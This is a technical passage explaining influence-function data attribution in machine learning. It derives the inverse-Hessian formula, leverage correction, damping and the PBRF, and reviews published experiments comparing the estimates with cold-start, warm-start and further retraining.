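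On SST-2 and on Folktables, a census dataset used to predict income, subtracting the output of the run on the complete dataset left a shift that was shared by all the examples and changed from one epoch to the next. For their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the average output over all the runs that each left out one of the tested examples. This doesn't change the ranking for a given test input, but a score of zero now means that an example's effect is average for the group. That average may be large, and if every tested example were equally helpful, they would all score zero.

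Further training can take a lot of compute even though each run is short. One epoch for BERT took about 12 minutes, so 50 examples with 100 seeds each took roughly 1,000 GPU hours.

To check that the scores were useful, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the tested examples in three datasets and tried to identify them from their effects after one epoch. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The scores gave 0.995 on SST-2, 0.758 on a credit dataset and 0.627 on Folktables.

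It is still unclear how much further training to use. The effect may be too small to measure after too little training, and the result may no longer describe the original model after too much. Wei and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of simple approximations based on gradients and curvature could help to set the length. But choosing the length at which those approximations are most accurate would make the test circular if its purpose is to measure their accuracy.

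For some models, no amount of further training would be enough to measure an example's influence. Wei and colleagues mention that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has saturated on an example, meaning that the model has little left to learn from it. The two-point model without the penalty is an extreme case. At $(1,1)$, it fits both examples exactly, so every run stays there and B's measured effect is zero after any number of steps.

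## Why curvature-based estimates describe a response near the trained model

In the two-point example, the influence-function formula also gives B an effect of zero. The formula multiplies the inverse Hessian by the gradient of B's loss at the trained weights, and that gradient is zero once the model fits B exactly. The estimate matches the warm-start result but not the cold-start effect of −1, because the formula's derivation follows a single solution as an example's weight changes and does not depend on where training began.

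### From an example's weight to the parameters

Instead of deleting $z_k$ outright, suppose we lower its weight in the training loss by an amount $\epsilon$:

$$Q(\theta,\epsilon)=J(\theta)-\epsilon\,L(z_k,\theta).$$

With $\epsilon=0$ this is the ordinary training loss, and with $\epsilon=1/N$ the example has dropped out. The response function $r(\epsilon)$ gives the parameters that minimise $Q$ for each $\epsilon$, so $r(0)=\hat\theta$. The gradient of $Q$ is zero at any such minimum:

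$$\nabla J(r(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_k,r(\epsilon))=0.$$

Because this equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, its left side never changes, and we can differentiate it with respect to $\epsilon$ and set the result to zero. The chain rule gives

$$\big[\nabla^2 J(r(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z_k,r(\epsilon))\big]\,r'(\epsilon)-\nabla L(z_k,r(\epsilon))=0.$$

At $\epsilon=0$ the bracket is just the Hessian $H$, which leaves $H\,r'(0)=\nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta)$, or

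$$r'(0)=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta).$$

The derivative $r'(0)$ is the rate at which the parameters start to move as $z_k$ loses weight. If they kept moving at that rate until the weight reached zero, the total change would be $\tfrac1N r'(0)$, which is the influence-function estimate for removing $z_k$.

The calculation assumes that $r$ exists and has a derivative. The implicit function theorem guarantees both if the loss has continuous second derivatives, its gradient is zero at $\hat\theta$, and its Hessian there is invertible, conditions that *Distributional Training Data Attribution* lists. Then exactly one smooth curve of solutions passes through $\hat\theta$ for $\epsilon$ in some interval around zero. The theorem does not give the interval's length, so the interval may end before $\epsilon$ reaches $1/N$.

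To read the formula as the effect of retraining without the example, we need four premises:

- The trained parameters are a stationary point of the training loss, meaning that its gradient is zero there.
- The Hessian is invertible.
- Removing the example completely has the same effect, in proportion, as slightly reducing its weight.
- Retraining ends at the solution on the curve through $\hat\theta$.

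A penalised logistic regression with plenty of data and enough training steps nearly meets all these conditions, but a neural network can violate all of them.

### Full removal and leverage

Even the simplest model shows the difference between a small reduction in weight and full removal. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, lowering the weight of the 6 gives

$$r(\epsilon)=\frac{3-6\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

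The slope is −3 at $\epsilon=0$ but about −5.3 at $\epsilon=1/4$, where the 6 is fully removed. The mean moves faster as the 6 loses weight because the 6 contributes some of the curvature that resists the movement. The influence function uses the Hessian of the full dataset, which still includes that curvature, so it predicts a change of −0.75 instead of −1. It also predicts a change of +0.75 from adding a second 6, because a first-order estimate treats adding and removing symmetrically, but the true change is only +0.6.

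The error can be much larger. Take the two-point model with the weight penalty, whose trained weights are about $(1.000,\,0.981)$. The model predicts 1.980 for example B, whose target is 2, so B's loss has a gradient of about $(-0.0196,\,-0.0196)$. The Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.5\\0.5&0.51\end{pmatrix},$$

and the formula gives

$$\tfrac12 H^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}-0.0196\\-0.0196\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.0004\\-0.0189\end{pmatrix}.$$

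The predicted change in the second weight is −0.019, but the true change is −0.981 whether retraining starts cold or warm, as long as it runs to convergence. The whole error comes from treating full removal as a small change, because the estimate's other premises hold here. The model has converged, the Hessian is invertible, and the loss has only one minimum.

Statisticians measure an example's hold on its own prediction by its leverage. For a linear model with squared error, the leverage of an example with input $x_k$ is

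$$h_k=\tfrac1N\,x_k^{\top}H^{-1}x_k .$$

Leverage is the rate at which the model's prediction for an example changes with that example's own target. B has a leverage of about 0.981, so raising its target by 0.1 would raise the model's prediction for it by 0.098. Training on B has moved the prediction close to B's target, so the error on B is tiny, and so is its gradient. A model trained without B would have an error of 1.02 on it, about 52 times as large.

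Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage repairs it:

$$\frac{-0.0189}{1-0.981}\approx-0.981 .$$

(The rounded figures give −0.99; with more digits the result is −0.981.) The repair is exact for squared error. Removing the example changes the Hessian from $H$ to $H-\tfrac1N x_kx_k^{\top}$, and a standard identity for inverting such a matrix says that

$$\big(H-\tfrac1N x_kx_k^{\top}\big)^{-1}x_k=\frac{H^{-1}x_k}{1-h_k}.$$

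The same division turns −0.75 into −1 for the mean, where the 6 has a leverage of one quarter.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) builds an attribution method on this correction. For each example, the method takes one Newton step on the loss without that example, moving to the minimum of a quadratic approximation at the trained parameters. In logistic regression, this again divides the influence estimate by $1-h_k$, where the leverage $h_k$ also depends on how confident the model is. The method estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the corrected effects of its members.

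They tested the method on logistic regressions that classified images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set and refitting the model. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effects, while the rescaled estimates were almost always close to the truth. In another test, they added a mislabelled test image to the training data. Influence functions underestimated how much removing it would change the model's prediction for that image, which is a problem for anyone using them to look for poisoned data.

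The correction matters most when the model has many parameters relative to the number of examples. In a linear regression with $d$ weights, no penalty and an invertible Hessian, the leverages add up to $d$, so their average over $N$ examples is $d/N$. With a hundred times as many examples as weights, the average correction is about 1%. In the two-point model without a penalty, $d=N=2$ and both examples have a leverage of exactly 1, so the corrected estimate for B is zero divided by zero. No formula of this kind could do better, because the result of deleting B depends on where training starts.

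Correcting for leverage can also change rankings, since examples differ in leverage. Li and colleagues compared removing examples with increasing their weight in their logistic regression, computing both effects exactly. The two rankings of the training examples differed, and they diverged further as the size of the increase changed. The inverse-Hessian ranking also agreed less with the exact effect of extra weight as that weight grew.

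### A nearby solution that retraining may miss

The usual derivation assumes a convex loss, the assumption that neural networks most obviously break. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves that part of the argument does not need convexity. Theorem 1 assumes only that the loss has continuous second derivatives and an invertible Hessian at some point $\theta_0$. For any small enough change in the example weights, exactly one point near $\theta_0$ has the same training gradient under the new weights as $\theta_0$ had under the old ones. This point moves smoothly with the weights, at the rate given by the inverse-Hessian formula.

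For small enough changes to the loss, if $\theta_0$ is a stationary point, the gradient there is zero, so the nearby point is a stationary point of the changed loss. If $\theta_0$ is also a strict local minimum, so is the nearby point. The proof applies the implicit function theorem to the equation for the gradients and requires no assumption about the shape of the loss further away.

But Schioppa and colleagues also point out that, although the theorem shows that a nearby solution exists, nothing guarantees that retraining on the changed loss will reach it. A run from new initial weights may reach a different minimum.

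Even a warm start can move away from the influence-function prediction if the trained parameters are at a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Suppose the loss near the trained parameters is $\tfrac12a^2-\tfrac12b^2$, and removing an example subtracts $cb$ for some small positive $c$. The influence function correctly predicts the new stationary point, at $b=-c$. But gradient descent from $b=0$ moves towards positive $b$, because the loss falls in that direction, and each step takes it further from the predicted point.

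The two-point model without a penalty shows the same problem at a minimum. As long as B has any weight, the loss has only one minimum, at $(1,1)$, and a cold start will reach it after enough steps. Any partial reduction of B's weight, even by 99%, therefore leaves the final solution unchanged, as the influence function predicts. When the weight reaches zero, the minimum widens into the line $w_1=1$, and the cold-start solution jumps to $(1,0)$, which the influence function fails to predict.

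### What damping does to the question

Large networks also tend to have Hessians that we cannot usefully invert. One reason appears in a network with a single output that fits its training set exactly under squared error. Each example then adds curvature in only one direction, so $N$ examples leave at least $d-N$ of the $d$ parameter directions with no curvature. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reports that Hessians were typically singular or nearly so, even in the small networks used to study curvature approximations. Dividing by a curvature near zero makes the estimated response very large.

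The standard remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian and replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. It looks like a numerical precaution, but Bae and colleagues show that it changes the counterfactual. The damped formula is the first-order response of a different training problem,

$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta}\;J(\theta)-\epsilon\,L(z_k,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2 .$$

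The last term penalises distance from the trained parameters. Its gradient is zero at $\hat\theta$, so a fully trained model stays there until we change the data. Its second derivative is the $\lambda I$ in the formula. An ordinary weight penalty instead pulls the parameters towards zero and helps determine where training ends.

Damping shrinks the response most in flat directions. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, damping $\lambda$ means dividing by $\mu+\lambda$ instead of $\mu$. If the curvature is ten times the damping, 91% of the response remains, but if it is a tenth of the damping, only 9% does. Flat directions are also where a cold start and a warm start can end furthest apart, so damping suppresses much of the difference between them. With very strong damping, the scores rank the examples much as they would without the Hessian.

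In the penalised two-point model, a damping of $\lambda=0.095$ shrinks the second weight's response from its true value of −0.981 to −0.093. The same penalty earlier matched 100 steps of warm-start retraining. They match because, in a nearly flat direction, $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ move the parameters by about $\eta T$ times the gradient, while damping limits the movement to $1/\lambda$ times the gradient. The two movements agree when $\lambda$ is about $1/(\eta T)$, which is 0.1 here. A damped influence estimate therefore resembles a short warm start more than a complete one.

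We could also add the distance penalty to the short warm start. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) shows that repeated steps on the damped quadratic problem converge to the damped inverse-Hessian response if the steps are small enough to be stable. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* obtains influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation. The damped formula also has a statistical reading, in which we draw parameters from a distribution around the trained weights instead of using a single best set. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) finds that the damped formula is the leading term of the resulting influence, where $\lambda$ sets how tightly the distribution clusters.

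Other remedies prevent any movement along the flat directions. *Better Hessians Matter* uses a pseudo-inverse that ignores every direction whose curvature is below 0.0001 in magnitude. Schioppa and colleagues propose keeping only the directions with the largest curvature, which they find with an iterative method. Theorem 1 then applies to the parameters that can still move. These estimates also answer a narrower question, which is how the model would respond to the deletion if it could move only in some directions.

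Negative curvature is harder to remove. In the ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was around 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make every direction curve upward, and a direction with a curvature of 1 would then keep at most a sixth of its response.

### Unfinished training and the PBRF

Damping does not correct for unfinished training either. If training stopped early, the gradient at $\hat\theta$ is not zero. Theorem 1 still describes a nearby point where the leftover gradient is the same as before, but ordinary training would not generally stop there. Adding a distance penalty and continuing to train without the example would still move the model for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

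Bae and colleagues handle this by changing the loss so that the current parameters are already optimal. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the network's output on training example $i$, let $\hat y_i=y_i(\hat\theta)$ be its current output, and write $\ell_i(y)$ for the loss on that example as a function of the output. The Bregman divergence measures how far the loss at a new output lies above its tangent at the current one:

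$$D_i(y,\hat y_i)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(\hat y_i)-\nabla\ell_i(\hat y_i)^{\top}(y-\hat y_i).$$

For squared error, the divergence is $\tfrac12(y-\hat y_i)^2$, which does not depend on the target. For cross-entropy, minimising the divergence is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the correct labels. In both cases the divergence is zero when the output has not changed, and it cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs.

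The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, returns the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\hat y_i\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z_k,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2 .$$

The sum penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training data, including examples it still gets wrong. The middle term favors a higher loss on $z_k$, and the last term is the distance penalty from damping.

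At full removal, $\epsilon=1/N$, the middle term cancels the curved part of the divergence for $z_k$. This leaves a constant push on the output for $z_k$, equal to the gradient of its current loss and in the direction that increases that loss. An example that the model already fits perfectly exerts no push, so removing it has no effect under the PBRF. The PBRF therefore describes the trained model with one example partly undone, which can be very different from a model trained without that example.

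We can now differentiate the response in the same way as before. At $\epsilon=0$ and $\theta=\hat\theta$, every divergence has a zero gradient, so $\hat\theta$ is stationary however early training stopped. The second derivative of the divergence sum has two parts, one from the curvature of the loss in the outputs and one from the curvature of the network itself. The network's part is multiplied by the gradient of the divergence, which is zero, and so it vanishes. This leaves

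$$G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i^{\top}\,\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat y_i)\,J_i ,$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output $y_i$ with respect to the parameters. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The parameters respond at the rate

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta),$$

which is the damped influence function that researchers commonly use for neural networks. Bae and colleagues reach it by another route, replacing the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, then solving the simplified problem exactly.

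$G$ has no negative curvature when the loss is convex in the outputs, so adding any positive damping $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses this damped matrix alongside the damped Hessian because its network had many curvatures near zero. *Steering by Influence* (2026) gives the same justification and calls the classical formula undefined for modern networks. That claim is somewhat too strong, since Theorem 1 covers Hessians with negative curvature if they are invertible, though the solution may then be a saddle point.

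The two-point model that stopped after 20 steps shows the effect of the Bregman term. Over another 20 steps, the second weight rose less without A than with both examples, so the effect of deleting A was −0.019. With a damping of 0.5, which roughly corresponds to 20 steps at that learning rate, the PBRF gives −0.015 and the influence function gives −0.009. Both estimates have the right sign, and neither requires subtracting the result of a second run.

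Wei and colleagues derive a different formula for unfinished models by approximating further training on the complete data. They add to the example's gradient the amount it would change during that training. In our example, with the same damping, the estimate becomes −0.013. Existing methods leave this term out, partly for convenience and partly because it is small near a stationary point.

### Five differences between the formula and retraining

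Bae and colleagues break the difference between cold-start retraining and a practical influence estimate into five parts by changing one thing at a time. The table applies their sequence of changes to deleting B from the fully trained two-point model, with $\lambda=0.095$.

| Procedure | Difference from the previous row | Change in second weight, no weight penalty | Change in second weight, with weight penalty |
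|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | | −1 | −0.981 |
| Warm start | Warm-start gap | 0 | −0.981 |
| Warm start with a distance penalty | Proximity gap | 0 | −0.093 |
| PBRF | Non-convergence gap | 0 | −0.093 |
| First-order approximation of the PBRF | Linearization error | 0 | −0.014 |
| Approximate calculation of that formula | Solver error | 0 | −0.014 |

The whole discrepancy is a warm-start gap when there is no weight penalty. Adding the weight penalty makes cold and warm starts agree, and most of the discrepancy then comes from the distance penalty. If the PBRF treats the weight penalty like the rest of the loss, the non-convergence gap is zero because the model is linear and has finished training. The last row assumes an exact solve, which is easy for a two-by-two matrix.

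Bae and colleagues call the first three differences "gaps" because they are between answers to different questions, and the last two "errors" because they come from approximating a single answer. In the neural networks they tested, the three gaps together were much larger than the two errors.

### Approximating the formula in large models

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so solver error is unavoidable in practice. Iterative methods solve for the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without storing the Hessian. LiSSA, one of the most common, builds up the answer over thousands of steps. If it stops early, the answer's components along flat directions are still too small, which acts like extra damping. The solver can therefore slightly change the counterfactual that the estimate describes, as well as add numerical error.

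Three newer methods make the Gauss-Newton matrix itself easier to invert:

- **EK-FAC** treats each layer of the network separately, then approximates the layer's matrix by combining two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix with a million rows by two with a thousand rows each. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only for the parameters in one type of layer.
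- **DataInf** builds its matrix from the gradients of the training losses, also layer by layer, and swaps the order of averaging and inversion. The average of many inverses is cheap to compute because each matrix has a simple form, but it differs from the inverse of the average. For the numbers 1 and 3, the two results are 0.67 and 0.5.
- **Single-checkpoint TRAK** compresses the gradients with a random projection, then inverts the much smaller matrix that results, without damping. The full method of Park and colleagues averages over several trained models, which someone with only the final model cannot do.

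Wei and colleagues show that all three approximate the same local formula, each with its own simplifications. A better approximation of $G^{-1}$ reduces the solver error but does not change the other four differences.

### Was the reference built to fit the estimator?

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions". They prefer further training because it resembles what people do to networks in practice. Their objection has merit because Bae and colleagues arrived at the PBRF by asking which problem the influence-function formula approximates, and an estimator will naturally do well against a reference chosen this way.

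Bae and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the PBRF as the quantity that influence functions approximate. Developers need a target like this because a gap between an estimate and the result of retraining can come from a flaw in the algorithm or from the two measuring different things. Earlier studies reduced the mismatch by adding strong weight penalties or training to convergence. People do not usually train networks this way, and the PBRF requires neither. Bae and colleagues also argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not depend on the exact effect of retraining.

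The comparison is not a tautology either. Computing the PBRF means optimising the real, nonlinear network, so the first-order approximation could fail badly. It does fail for B in the penalised two-point model, where the influence function finds only 15% of the PBRF effect. But the agreement depends on the damping:

| Damping $\lambda$ | PBRF effect of deleting B | Influence estimate | Estimate as a share of the PBRF |
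|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.981 | −0.019 | 2% |
| 0.095 | −0.093 | −0.014 | 15% |
| 1 | −0.0097 | −0.0053 | 55% |
| 10 | −0.00098 | −0.00089 | 91% |

The estimate appears to improve from row to row because stronger damping brings the reference down to it, yet the estimate gets further from the retraining effect of −0.981. Bae and colleagues set $\lambda$ to only 0.001 in most of their experiments, so heavy damping is not an obvious explanation for the agreement they found. But many of a network's curvatures can be smaller than 0.001, so whether that value is small depends on the network.

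Close agreement with the PBRF is good evidence that an algorithm computes the local response accurately. We need separate evidence to know whether that response tells us much about how the model came to behave as it does. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* evaluates its estimates against the PBRF and acknowledges that it does not test this link. According to the paper, influence functions will probably miss changes that are far from linear, such as the formation of complex circuits during training or a reorganisation of the model's internal representations.

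## How closely the estimates match each kind of retraining

In 2017, Koh and Liang tested influence functions by comparing their estimates with retraining. For one misread test digit, they found the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects and retrained the classifier without each of them in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. The classifier was a logistic regression with a convex loss, so cold and warm starts should have given much the same answer. The estimates stayed accurate with a faster solver that sampled training images at random and never used some of them.

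They repeated the test on a convolutional network, this time using warm starts and the 100 images with the largest estimates. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) describe this as one of the few demonstrations that influence estimates can work in a deep network, but note that the network had only about 2,600 parameters.

Choosing the images with the largest estimates also made good agreement more likely. Large effects are easier to distinguish from the noise of retraining, and the test would probably have excluded any image whose effect the formula badly underestimated.

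### Failures in deeper networks

Basu and colleagues started with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. It had one hidden layer of five units and classified irises by species. They trained it on the full dataset for 60,000 steps, then removed one example at a time and continued training from the trained parameters for 7,500 steps. The Spearman correlation between the estimates and the measured effects was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.508 without it. Correlations were also lower in larger networks, falling from 0.82 to 0.56 when the hidden layers were widened from 8 units to 50, and dropping considerably in a network eight layers deep.

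Basu and colleagues blame the linear approximation, because the estimated parameter changes were much further from the real ones without the weight penalty. Retraining may also have been too short. The unpenalised network had a singular Hessian, so they added a damping of 0.001, which lets the estimate move by 1,000 times the gradient in a flat direction. Gradient descent needs a learning rate of about 0.13 to move that far in 7,500 steps. At a lower rate, the measured changes would be smaller than the estimates even if the linear approximation were perfect.

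They then tested larger networks and datasets. For a six-layer convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST with a weight penalty, the estimates correlated significantly with the retraining results for the most influential images, as they had for Koh and Liang's network. In other experiments, the quality of the estimates depended heavily on the architecture and even on the choice of test example. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, the retraining results were noisy and sometimes inaccurate.

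According to Wei and colleagues, every experiment in the 2020 paper used warm starts, which took less compute than cold starts. If so, these failures did not come from comparing a local estimate with a cold start, and the estimates failed to match the kind of retraining they should resemble most.

### Cold starts, warm starts and the PBRF

Bae and colleagues tested influence estimates against cold starts, warm starts and the PBRF in the same networks. They trained a network for $K$ epochs, picked 20 training examples at random and deleted them one at a time. The cold start used the original initial weights and ran for $1.5K$ epochs, following the original batch order for the first $K$. The warm start continued from the trained weights for another $K/2$ epochs, and the PBRF optimisation ran for equally long. They computed the estimates with LiSSA, using the Gauss-Newton Hessian and a damping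 of 0.001.

The table gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation, between the estimated and measured changes in test loss for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The multilayer perceptron has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and the other four networks are convolutional.

| Network | Pearson, cold start | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, cold start | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, PBRF |
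|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Only the PBRF, which penalises changes to the model's weights and to its other predictions, agrees well with the influence-function estimates in all five of the paper's networks. The estimates don't reliably predict warm-start retraining, since their correlation with its results is almost zero for ResNet-20 and negative for VGG13.

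Twenty deletions are too few to measure a weak correlation. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, 20 pairs will give a Pearson correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in 20. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the perceptron's 0.22 runs from about −0.25 to 0.60. Three of the ten Pearson correlations with retraining are beyond ±0.44, but they have mixed signs, and the strongest, −0.55, is doubtful because the paper's appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether influence estimates are closer to warm starts than to cold ones.

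The PBRF's advantage is much clearer. Even for ResNet-20, where the agreement was weakest, the interval for the PBRF is 0.57 to 0.92, compared with −0.43 to 0.46 for a warm start. The exact values are still uncertain, because one or two extreme examples can produce a high Pearson correlation in a sample of 20. This may be why LeNet's Pearson correlation is 0.93 when its Spearman correlation is only 0.52.

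Bae and colleagues also chose their examples at random, whereas Koh and Liang had chosen those with the largest estimates. Most randomly chosen examples have little effect, so the noise in retraining matters more. This choice could explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

### Removing the effect of longer training

In their early version of further training, Bae and colleagues continued training from the trained weights twice, once with the full dataset and once without the example. They subtracted one set of final weights from the other and added the difference to the weights they had started from.

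They tested this with small perceptrons on four datasets. Two involve predicting a number (the strength of concrete or the energy efficiency of a building), and the other two are MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs. For these comparisons, they calculated the influence estimates with the full Hessian. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Dataset | Cold start | Warm start | Corrected warm start | PBRF |
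|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | −0.16 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | −0.19 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The correction raised the correlation with warm-start results on all four datasets. It could change the correlation because Bae and colleagues subtracted weights. Subtracting the same number from every loss for a test example would have left the correlation unchanged. Adding the difference in weights to the original weights measures the effect of the deletion at the original model, while a plain warm start measures it at a model that has trained for longer and may respond differently.

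This also helps explain the high correlation in the iris experiment with a weight penalty. That network had trained for 60,000 steps, so 7,500 more would have changed little apart from the effect of the deletion. Training also used the whole dataset at every step, which removed the noise from random batches. Warm-start retraining can match influence estimates well under these conditions, but people rarely train large networks this way.

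### Which differences were largest

Bae and colleagues also measured the three gaps and two errors that separate an influence estimate from a cold start. For each change in the procedure, they calculated the average distance between the outputs of the two resulting networks on the training data. These are some of their results:

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
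|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The models have different kinds of output, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In every neural network, the gaps are much larger than the errors. The warm-start gap accounts for nearly all of the difference in AlexNet. In ResNet-20 and the transformer, the non-convergence gap is slightly larger than the warm-start gap, so replacing a cold start with a warm one would still leave a large part of the difference.

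An error can be much smaller than the gaps and still make an estimate inaccurate, because the gaps include changes that have little to do with the deleted example, such as the effect of longer training. The estimates can rank examples correctly only if the errors are small compared with the effect of one deletion, which may itself be tiny. ResNet-20 may be an example. Its two errors add up to about 0.003 and its gaps to more than 13, but its estimates have a correlation of only 0.81 with the PBRF.

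The researchers then varied the perceptron experiment to see what affects each part of the difference. Stronger weight penalties reduced all five parts, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply raised the linearization error and increased the warm-start gap.

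Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong effect of depth. But the two papers measured different things. Basu and colleagues measured correlations with warm-start results, which can fall even when the distances between outputs hardly change.

### How quickly predictions fade

Bae and colleagues checked the estimates against the retrained model only at the end of retraining. Schioppa and colleagues checked them step by step and found that they got worse the longer retraining went on.

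They began with a bound on how far two training runs can drift apart. Both runs start at the same parameters and use the same batches and learning rates, but one of them gives an example a slightly different weight, with the change equal to $\epsilon$. At a step with learning rate $\eta$, this change can push the runs apart by at most $C\epsilon\eta$, where $C$ limits how strongly the new weight affects the gradient. Any distance already between the runs can also grow, because each run now calculates its gradient at different parameters. If moving the parameters by one unit changes the gradient by at most $A$, each step multiplies the existing distance by at most $1+A\eta$. These factors compound. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, the distance between the runs is at most

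$$C\epsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big).$$

With $A=1$ and $C\epsilon=0.001$, for example, the bound is about 0.008 when $S=1$ but about 110 when $S=5$.

This is a worst case, and some models never come close to it. When we fit the mean of a set of numbers, the curvature is 1 and each step multiplies the existing distance by $1-\eta$, so the distance between the runs converges to a constant. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the runs of a real network diverge.

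Schioppa and colleagues took partly trained models, BERT on SST-2 and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and continued training with extra weight on 16 training examples. In both, the distance from an unaltered run grew exponentially with $S$, the sum of the learning rates, at a fast rate at first and then a slower one. In BERT's slower phase, the growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of $S$. At the learning rate of 0.00001 they give for BERT, the distance would double roughly every 500 to 2,300 steps.

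The measured growth rates varied with $\epsilon$, which is evidence that the linear approximation had failed. If the change were proportional to $\epsilon$, every value of $\epsilon$ would give the same growth rate. Exponential growth alone is weaker evidence, because a change can grow exponentially and still be proportional to $\epsilon$.

They then tested the predictions. In each experiment, they chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples and calculated influence scores once, at the starting checkpoint. They continued training with reduced weight on one training example at a time and compared the test losses after each step with those of an unaltered run. Both runs used the same batches and random choices for dropout. The comparison therefore corrected for longer training and removed most of the noise, making it a fairer test than a plain warm start.

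For BERT, the scores correlated strongly with the measured changes after a few steps, but the correlation then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. The ResNet's correlation fell more slowly but was never high, peaking at about 0.3 for a simple score that multiplies the gradients of the training and test examples without using the Hessian. Starting from a later BERT checkpoint gave the same pattern. BERT's correlation fell more slowly when the researchers fine-tuned it with plain stochastic gradient descent, so the Adam optimiser may cause some of the rapid decline.

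The results might have been better with a smaller change in weight. The researchers subtracted a hundredth of the example's loss from the average loss of every batch. Removing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images reduces its average weight by only 1/50,000, 500 times less, so the response to a real deletion could stay close to linear for longer.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to judge influence functions by retraining from scratch, because influence functions can only predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning. That amount depends on the model. The penalised iris network still had a correlation of 0.97 after 7,500 steps. The PBRF also kept a high correlation with influence estimates after half the original number of epochs, but it penalises the movement that would otherwise make two runs diverge.

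### Comparison with further training

Wei and colleagues compared estimates from a wider range of methods with the results of further training, averaged over 100 seeds, on CIFAR-10, SST-2 and their tabular datasets. For each dataset, they measured how 50 or 100 training examples affected the losses on many test examples.

They scored the methods by cosine similarity, which multiplies each estimated effect by the corresponding measured effect, adds up the products, and divides the total by the Euclidean norms of both sets of effects. A value of 1 means the estimates are exactly proportional to the measured effects. Cosine similarity is stricter than the Pearson correlation because adding a constant to every estimate can lower the cosine similarity but doesn't change the Pearson correlation.

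Grad-Dot, the same product of gradients that Schioppa and colleagues had tested, was one of the best methods early in further training, but it got worse as training continued. Estimates that used the Hessian, calculated with LiSSA or the conjugate gradient method, held steady or improved, but never matched further training as closely as Grad-Dot did at its best. DataInf is supposed to use curvature, but its scores were very similar to Grad-Dot's, typically with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and generally matched further training slightly better.

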